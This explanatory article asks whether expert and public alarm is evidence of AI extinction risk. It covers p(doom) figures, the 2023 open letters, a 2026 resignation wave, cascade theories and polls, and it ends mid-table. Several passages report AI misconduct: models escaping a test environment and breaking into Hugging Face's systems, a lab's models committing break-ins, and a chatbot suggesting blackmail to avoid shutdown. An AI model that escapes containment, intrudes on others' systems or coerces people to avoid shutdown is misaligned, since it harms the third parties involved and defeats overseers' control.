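# Expert and public mood as evidence about AI risk

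## What is meant by the mood about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, anywhere from fraud and cyberattacks to the death of everyone. The term existential risk covers only human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. No one can estimate existential risk from past cases, because there are none. Many people therefore judge it by how frightened AI researchers seem to be, but it is unclear how much they can learn about the danger that way.

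The mood about AI risk is the general level of worry or calm that an observer infers from informal signs, without a systematic count. Its largest component is expert alarm, meaning public expressions of serious worry by people who research or build AI. The mood also depends on the observer, since two people who follow different social media accounts and read different newspapers can honestly report different moods in the same week.

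### The signs

Resignations are the most visible sign of the mood about AI risk. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a post accusing frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People who stay in their jobs also post about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

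Mood also shows in how people talk at gatherings. In October 2026 the writer Eli Pariser spent a weekend at The Curve, a Berkeley conference that draws a few hundred researchers, lab executives, activists, funders and politicians. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) described it as warm and chatty on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath. Marketplace's *At this San Francisco picnic, people share their AI anxieties* (2026) describes a gathering of a couple of dozen people that same month, in a park the organizer picked because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Everyone the reporter spoke with was anxious, and some were rearranging their lives. But the invitation was to discuss calls to slow AI down, so people who think AI is fine were presumably less likely to come.

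Open letters, quoted probabilities and the tone of press coverage are also signs of the mood, and need more explanation below. Press coverage reaches far more people than any conference. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), written for the US broadcaster NPR, asks a fair question in its headline, but anyone who saw only the headline would assume these people are worried and wonder only why.

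### Surveys, forecasts and arguments

In a survey, someone chooses whom to ask, puts the same questions to all of them and reports how many answered. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 replies. That is a low response rate, and most of the safety researchers who replied came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Critics can point to these weaknesses because Field published them. They can't check impressions from a picnic or a social media feed in the same way, because there is no list of the people who kept quiet.

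A forecast is a probability or a number with a date attached, so later events can check it. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, as of June 2022. They expected 12.7%, but the result was 50.3% (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). A mood of dread can't be checked against results in this way. Hubinger's 10% is closer to a forecast, since it has an outcome and a deadline, but it is nearly impossible to score. Survival until 2036 is the more likely result on Hubinger's own numbers, so survival would not show that the estimate was wrong, and otherwise no one would be left to check it.

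An argument consists of reasons that a person can examine without knowing who put them forward. One example is instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task. A reader can attack or defend that claim without knowing how worried its proponents are. Someone who relies on the mood adopts the conclusion without examining the reasons. This isn't foolish in itself, and most patients rely on their doctors in the same way, but it works only if the worried people are reliable.

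### Who the experts are

The word "expert" covers groups with different knowledge and motives. Safety researchers at frontier labs, universities and nonprofits study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Many chose the work because they were already worried. Other researchers at frontier labs train the models and turn them into products. They see systems before the public does, but they may not think about catastrophe at work. Academic machine-learning researchers mostly lack that early access, but they also have less financial stake in a particular company. Professional forecasters know how often confident predictions fail, and the best of them, called superforecasters, have track records of unusual accuracy. But forecasters usually know much less about AI than the other groups.

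These groups express different levels of concern. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and industry engineers and researchers 3.57, though the safety group had only about ten people. An observer who hears mainly from safety researchers will therefore infer a much darker mood than one who hears mainly from academics. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), the alarm of September 2026 started with three researchers at one company, a small part of one group.

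### p(doom)

People now express much of their mood about AI risk as a p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums, apparently in 2009, and reached newspapers in 2023. Grey and Segerie list estimates from 0%, by the investor Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their list also includes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at under 0.01%. They warn that many of the people quoted give no time frame, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some wider catastrophe.

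Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board, gave roughly 20% for human extinction and a little under 50% for humanity somehow ruining its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI. A journalist could accurately quote either figure, depending on how alarming the story was meant to be. Reports of a single person's estimate can also differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, at about 50%, while Axios puts him at 10% to 20%. Hinton has given over 50% as his personal impression and 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of others.

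The period a number covers can change its meaning just as much. Suppose the risk is a constant 10% per decade. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the same belief gives a p(doom) of 10% over ten years and 65% over a hundred. A risk of 10% over a century, by contrast, is only about 1% per decade. Two people who both say "ten per cent" could therefore differ tenfold about the next decade. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", readers couldn't tell whether this was more or less pessimistic than Hubinger's 10%.

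Some estimates are also conditional. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who agreed with him but thought superintelligence had only a 20% chance of being created this century would give 10% for the century, if they ignored other routes to disaster.

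Even people who agree on the outcome, date and conditions can give very different probabilities. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four component probabilities and call the job of putting numbers on them "daunting". It is hard partly because modest differences in the components compound. If a catastrophe requires four things to happen, and someone gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 41%. At 60% each, the total is 13%, about a third as much.

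What speakers mean also differs from what listeners hear. Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear a level of risk that would ground an aircraft. Both readings are reasonable, and a reader often can't tell which one the speaker meant.

Summaries of many people's estimates can also mislead, because the mean and the median can differ widely. Imagine five researchers whose answers are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is 21.6%. If the most worried researcher comes down from 90% to 50%, the mean drops to 13.6% and the median stays at 5%. Answers were similarly lopsided in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the mean was 14.4% and the median 5%. The median better describes a typical researcher, but someone who thinks each of the five is equally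 likely to be right, and has nothing else to go on, should use the mean. An observer of the mood may get an impression that matches neither figure, because the researcher at 90% has the strongest reason to speak up.

### The letters of 2023

Expert worry about AI first became general news in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's page for the letter lists 31,810 signatures, but an early account gave over 50,000 within two months, so the number is a little uncertain.

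A signature on the pause letter was good evidence that someone was concerned about AI but poor evidence of what concerned them, even though the signatures together looked like a mass declaration of existential fear. For *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, chiefly the earliest signatories. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi had signed while disagreeing "with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole text. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and careless engineering. The letter covered some of these worries, since it mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. Struckman and Kupiec concede that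 their sample was tiny and biased, but every signatory they heard from thought that AI development was moving too fast.

The second letter left less room for this. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with work against pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the organizers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts shared this concern. In other words, they wanted to change the mood by making a private worry visible.

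The statement worked, partly because of who signed it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta did. Other signatories included a congressman, a climate scientist and Bill Gates, whom the organizers listed under "Other Notable Figures", separately from the AI scientists. The sentence they signed gave no probability or date. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly sign it, since a 1% chance of losing everyone is enough to justify a global priority.

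Headlines about the statement were less restrained than the statement itself. The Center for AI Safety, which organized it, headed its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a claim about the size of the danger, whereas the signatories had endorsed a claim about priorities. A story published the same day by the German broadcaster DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), attributed the warning in its headline to executives and did not mention the scientists who had signed.

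### From alarm to danger

By 2026 commentators were freely treating the mood as evidence of danger. A journalist at Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's confidence, and Hubinger's quick agreement, "underscored the gravity and the urgency of the situation". Grey and Segerie reason in much the same way, in more careful language. They argue that the scenarios deserve serious attention because knowledgeable people, some of whom built the systems in question, put substantial probability on catastrophe.

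1. The people who build the most capable AI know it best.
2. Those people are alarmed.
3. So the danger is probably serious.

Builders do have better information than the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. But knowing what a model did in last month's tests is different from knowing whether its successors will escape human control, which also depends on governments, competitors and systems that nobody has built. Among Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while the safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about the technical side of machine learning. AI experts have also been poor at predicting their own field. Grey and Segerie report that in Steinhardt's contests, the forecasters expected too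 little progress and the experts expected even less. If builders forecast badly too, they could be too calm about AI risk as easily as too frightened.

It is harder than it looks to establish that the people building AI are alarmed. A senior Anthropic researcher wrote in a public post that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026), but this is one insider's reading of the mood at one company. LeCun has also built a lot of AI, and he is not alarmed. People also dispute whether builders say publicly what they believe. Many took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, since it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon complained instead that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and admit to fear in private. The public mood may therefore exaggerate what builders believe or, if Coxon is right,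 understate it.

Even if the people building AI know best and are alarmed, their alarm is evidence of danger only if they would be noticeably calmer in a world where AI was safe, and they might not be. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, long before any capable system existed. That may have been foresight, or it may show that people can come to fear AI with little evidence. People who join a safety team because they are worried will stay worried for at least a while, whatever they find there, and colleagues who have persuaded one another don't provide independent evidence.

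The kind of danger also matters. The computer scientist Cal Newport, replying to the September warnings, argued that the cause for concern was one narrow type of product, AI agents that run unsupervised for long stretches with hazardous tools. He argued that companies could simply stop racing to make those agents more powerful. On that view, the builders could be right to be alarmed, but the public would still be wrong to conclude that AI in general is on course to kill everyone.

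## How does one researcher's warning become a wave of alarm?

Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the alarm of September 2026, but people inside the frontier labs had already raised similar concerns that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July employees of several rival labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole industry.

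The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but weren't asking for one yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories turned to government because each company expects to lose ground to less careful rivals if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each player has a reason not to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the statement that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

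*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a GitHub user's first-day copy of the signatory list, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) put the number at 1,224 and called the letter the most important open letter in years. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind. So more than a thousand insiders had endorsed a warning about recursive self-improvement six weeks before Coxon posted anything.

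Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) also backed the letter, in *STATEMENT* on 4 August. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, the same day. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

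### The resignation and the replies

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only four months of that at Anthropic, and he left before his shares there vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he posted a seven-message thread on X. In the first message he accused both companies of racing irresponsibly toward self-improving superintelligence. In the third he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He later suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary.

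Evan Hubinger replied that the chance of extinction within a decade was more than 10%. His reply came 83 minutes after the post it quoted, according to the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but he called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

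The press picked up the story overnight. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive, and the Semafor newsletter item *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) linked to it at 6:33 the next morning, New York time. By that night, Coxon had been on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

### The lab leaders and the politicians

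On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that Altman soon made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), in The New York Times, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

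The chief executives had not adopted Coxon's position. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), found that the two texts agree on the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". It is unclear how much the thread changed Amodei's mind, since he had signed the July statement and Berkowitz said the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response. The thread may mostly have affected the timing and the size of the audience.

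The reaction in Washington was quick but shallow. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. Their ideas included a special session, a select committee and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. The Republican leaders who controlled the agenda showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections.

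On 15 September, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Senator Sanders and Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, were on the same side. Eight days later Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By then other senators were openly scornful. Ted Cruz, who had called the risk "scary as hell" in the first days, told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that much of what he had heard looked like giant companies seeking rules that would lock out competitors. Within two weeks, the most prominent Republican to express fear had shifted from talking about the danger to talking about companies' motives. The two views are compatible, since a company can exploit a real danger.

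### Why this warning and not the others?

Other insiders had given much the same warning before, and some were far better known. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put Leike's post at 6.1 million views and Sharma's at roughly 1 million in its first two days. By 13 September Coxon's first post had reached 169 million views, according to paddo, or about 28 times Leike's total. Hinton's warning came in a newspaper interview and has no comparable count.

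X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen. One person can add several views by scrolling past the post more than once, so the 169 million views came from a smaller, unknown number of people. The count also depends on how widely X's recommendation algorithm showed the post. It doesn't measure how many people read to the end, believed what they read or became more worried.

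Coxon's first post had about 164,000 reposts, or one for every thousand views. Sharma's had around 5,000, or one for every two hundred. People who saw Sharma's post were therefore about five times as likely to repost it, probably because it mostly stayed among people who already cared about the subject, while Coxon's reached a great many who didn't. When Zeteo copied Coxon's thread, the post about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million views, while Fortune reported over 150 million for the first post at about the same time. If those counts are roughly comparable, most of the screens that showed the accusation of gambling with lives never showed the sentence about extinction, at least not in the thread itself.

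How far a warning spreads also has little to do with the authority of the person who gives it. Hinton is a Nobel laureate and Leike ran a large part of OpenAI's safety work, while Coxon was a young researcher whose job was not safety. If more credible people reached larger audiences, the three warnings would rank in a different order. Social scientists have studied for decades how warnings spread, and their theories may explain the ranking better.

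### Social amplification

Kasperson and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while others that experts consider serious get little attention. In their account, news of a hazard passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each station selects parts of the message, adds an interpretation and passes it on. People's reactions then lead to new laws, protests or lost sales, which become news themselves and continue the process. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is a standard example, because it had few if any direct victims but did lasting damage to the nuclear industry. Stations can also weaken the message, as with radon gas in homes, which causes many lung cancers but very little alarm.

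The September episode follows this description closely. On 9 September PBS News Hour, an American television programme, relayed the Wall Street Journal's coverage by interviewing its reporter, according to the listing for *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Some of the message was lost as it spread. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon's argument was more specific than the summary that spread, since he had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Zeteo listed Wolfe under the headline "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon", although Wolfe had declined to give odds of extinction. The reactions then became news too, and stories about Congress and Amodei's essay kept the resignation in the headlines after it was old.

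Kasperson and colleagues named four features of a message that tend to amplify it: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. Coxon's warning was dramatic, and a young man walking away from a rich company is a powerful symbol. Public disputes between experts usually make an audience more uneasy, but here there was a striking lack of dispute. paddo observed that colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time several senior people replied and agreed.

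The theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because we can say that society amplified a warning that spread or dampened one that didn't. It would not have helped an observer on 7 September predict that Coxon's thread would get more attention than Sharma's. "Amplification" also implies that the risk has a true size against which to compare the public's reaction. For an industrial chemical, experts' estimates can serve as that baseline. But experts disagree enormously about existential risk from AI, and some of them started the alarm, so no one can say whether the public reaction was larger or smaller than the danger.

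### Availability cascades

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds a social theory on this finding. When someone voices a fear, people who hear it find it easier to picture, so it seems more plausible. Some of them repeat it, which makes it easier still for others to picture. People with doubts may keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant, so the fear meets less opposition than it would if everyone were frank. Kuran and Sunstein called the activists who try to start this process "availability entrepreneurs".

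Hubinger's 10% estimate appeared in Axios, Fortune, Zeteo and Scientific American within three days in September, usually next to the same quotation. A reader who saw it in all four would probably have felt that it was widely known, even though they had seen one person's estimate four times and learned nothing more about the risk after the first.

There are also signs of the social pressure that Kuran and Sunstein described. The senior House Democrat who told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon spoke only anonymously. But people in Congress ask for anonymity for many reasons, and the pressure can't have been very strong if three Republican senators were ready to dismiss the warnings on the record two weeks later. The larger gap in the evidence is whether people found the claim more plausible because they kept hearing it, as an availability cascade requires. Only opinion polls, not view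 counts or headlines, can test that.

Inside the labs, the pressure may instead have been to stay quiet. Zeteo remarked that staff agreed with Coxon as if they had been "holding it in", and Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they already held once they see that others share them. If so, the replies on 9 September gave the public new information about what lab employees think, though not directly about the danger.

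Lichtenberg pointed out that in Kuran and Sunstein's theory, the claim that starts an availability cascade can be true, which critics of the September alarm often missed. A true warning can spread by the same repetition, for the same bad reasons, and to as many people as a false one. Showing that the alarm was a cascade therefore doesn't show that it was mistaken, only that its size is poor evidence either way.

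### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can lead even rational people to copy one another into a mistake. In the model, people decide one after another whether to accept a claim. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

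Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each person's private evidence points to the right answer two times in three. The first person has only their own evidence, so they follow it. If the second person's evidence agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people both accepted the claim, and the third person's evidence is against it. The first choice cancels the third person's own evidence. The second choice is still some evidence for the claim, because people are more likely to accept a claim when their evidence supports it. So the third person should accept it too. The fourth person knows that the third would have accepted the claim regardless, so they learn nothing from that choice and are in the same position as the third.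 From then on everyone copies, and nobody's evidence affects anyone else. If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel and the process starts again with the third.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
| One of each | the remainder | 2/9 |

The first two people start a cascade in seven cases out of nine, and there is about a 99% chance that one has begun by the sixth person. The cascade is wrong in two of those seven cases, or about 29% of the time. If people who are torn follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the figure is 20%. One person deciding alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a crowd of a million people who all agree because of a cascade is barely more reliable than any one of its members. If 25 people each reported their own evidence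 without seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

An outside observer can't tell a wrong cascade from a right one, because everyone agrees in both. In this example most cascades are right, since the evidence people start with is better than chance, so copying alone isn't a good reason to dismiss a claim. It makes more sense to count the crowd as roughly one opinion and look for other opinions that formed separately.

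The model fits September rather badly for the lab employees. Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked on AI safety and had every opportunity to form a view before Coxon's thread. Pachocki had published his warning two days earlier. Another supporter, Alex Turner, worked until June at Google DeepMind, where his "day job" was to think about how to prevent this kind of catastrophe. They may have timed their statements to Coxon's thread, but they can't have got their opinions from it. Colleagues may have influenced each other in the years before, but that is a separate problem and harder to measure.

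Politicians and journalists are much better candidates for a cascade. Most of them can't assess claims about recursive self-improvement, but they can all see who else is alarmed. The Democrat who doubted Coxon told Solender that "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when a select committee could do that work. That is reasonable for one office, but a legislature in which everyone reasons this way has very little independent information. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks many politicians were simply taking up an issue that was gaining attention. Still, a pure cascade would have drawn in nearly everyone, and the reaction split largely along party lines. Sanders and Gottheimer had also taken up the cause before the thread appeared.

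### A primed public and real incidents

Lichtenberg's favoured explanation concerns electricity more than extinction. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on, had become deeply unpopular in the United States. Independent polls found that opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter alone. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that September, 64% of respondents opposed building them rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. When Hinton resigned in 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and people were mostly amazed by it, but Coxon addressed a public that already resented the industry.

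This would explain the difference between 2023 and 2026 quite well. It is less clear why resentment about electricity bills should make people receptive to a claim about human extinction. Before the September wave, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Perhaps people clicked simply because they distrusted AI companies and were glad to hear an insider attack them.

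Another explanation is that the world had become more alarming and people noticed. This explanation most supports treating the mood as evidence, because it makes the wave a response to events. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon told Wired incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped push him to speak. Gottheimer and the state lawmakers also cited such incidents. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models in July and reported a fourth in the week Coxon resigned. On the day of the thread, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous unsolved questions in mathematics.

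But Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", a kind of problem that people have decades of practice in fighting, although he granted that alignment looks much harder. Someone could accept every reported fact about the break-ins and conclude only that the labs need better security. The incidents can explain why more people were paying attention to AI, but they don't establish whether people should have been talking about extinction.

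The July statement counts against both explanations. By then most Americans opposed data centres and the Hugging Face breach was fresh news. If a resentful public and a frightening incident were enough, the wave should have come in July. The statement also counts against paddo's theory that Coxon's thread spread because colleagues confirmed it, since more than a thousand insiders had signed the statement, far more than confirmed the thread.

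However, the document they signed was much milder, a careful request for governance tools with no villain and no deaths. Coxon's thread had a person who quit, two named companies and the possible end of the human race, and Hubinger added a number. Lambert thinks fear is the simplest story and the one people can't look away from, and he compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground that had dried out by September. One case isn't enough to confirm his account, but the contrast with July suggests that the form of the message mattered a great deal. Luck probably mattered too, though we can't test how much. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can start for reasons as trivial as the timing of an algorithm.

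### The press and paid promotion

Some critics suspected that the wave was organised, and part of this is established. Lambert states that Coxon arranged the Wall Street Journal exclusive before posting. paddo relays sceptics' finding that the story appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. People with something to announce normally deal with the press this way.

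Other claims go further than the evidence. Lambert guesses that Coxon told AI safety groups about the plan in group chats and asked them to spread the word. He calls the result "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) goes much further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleging that Coxon had feared AI for years before joining the labs and that an ideological network helped stage his resignation as part of a media strategy. But Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

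Coordination could explain the first hour but hardly 169 million views. Campaigners had wanted this kind of attention for years, and if a press exclusive and some friendly accounts could produce it, they would have done it before. Lambert believes that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected it. But if someone asked the earliest supporters to post, their posts are weaker evidence of how many people had independently reached the same view. Hubinger's estimate of the risk would still be worth the same, even if he had known about the thread in advance.

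Campaigners had also been openly paying for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described this work months before Coxon resigned. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator brought 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow brought 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, a topic that could include jobs as well as catastrophe.

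Sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose show ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. How creators present the material may matter more than who pays for it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told an audience of creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot had suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Those views mostly reflected the title, so they are poor evidence of how dangerous AI had become.

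The paid work probably helped to prepare an audience, but there is no evidence that it drove the September wave. The two sponsored videos whose view counts are known had 3.4 million views between them, about 2% as many as Coxon's first post. On the other side, Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump had backed well-funded political groups that attacked people worried about AI as "doomers".

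## Does news of alarmed experts change what the public believes?

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that news of alarmed experts can make people more afraid of an AI catastrophe, at least briefly. It is harder to establish whether the wave of September 2026 did so across a whole country. Pollsters found a lot of worry within days of Coxon's resignation, but they had also found a lot in the spring, and very few had asked the same question both times.

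### The polls of September 2026

News outlets described one of the first polls, from Politico, in noticeably different words. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described this as fear. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it, and a single poll can't show that their feelings have changed, as "now" implies.

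Other pollsters followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% thought it was "about right" and 8% thought it was "too slow".

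A poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Quinnipiac's later figure of 73% is nearly three times as high, but it measured concern about extinction, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that fear grew over the summer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully tell one pollster that it was unlikely and tell the other that they were concerned about it. Only a question repeated in the same words can show whether people changed their minds.

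### Did the answers change?

Several pollsters had asked about the pace of AI earlier in the year, in words close to AP-NORC's. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and reported that roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) asked in May, in its regular poll for The Economist.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
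|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
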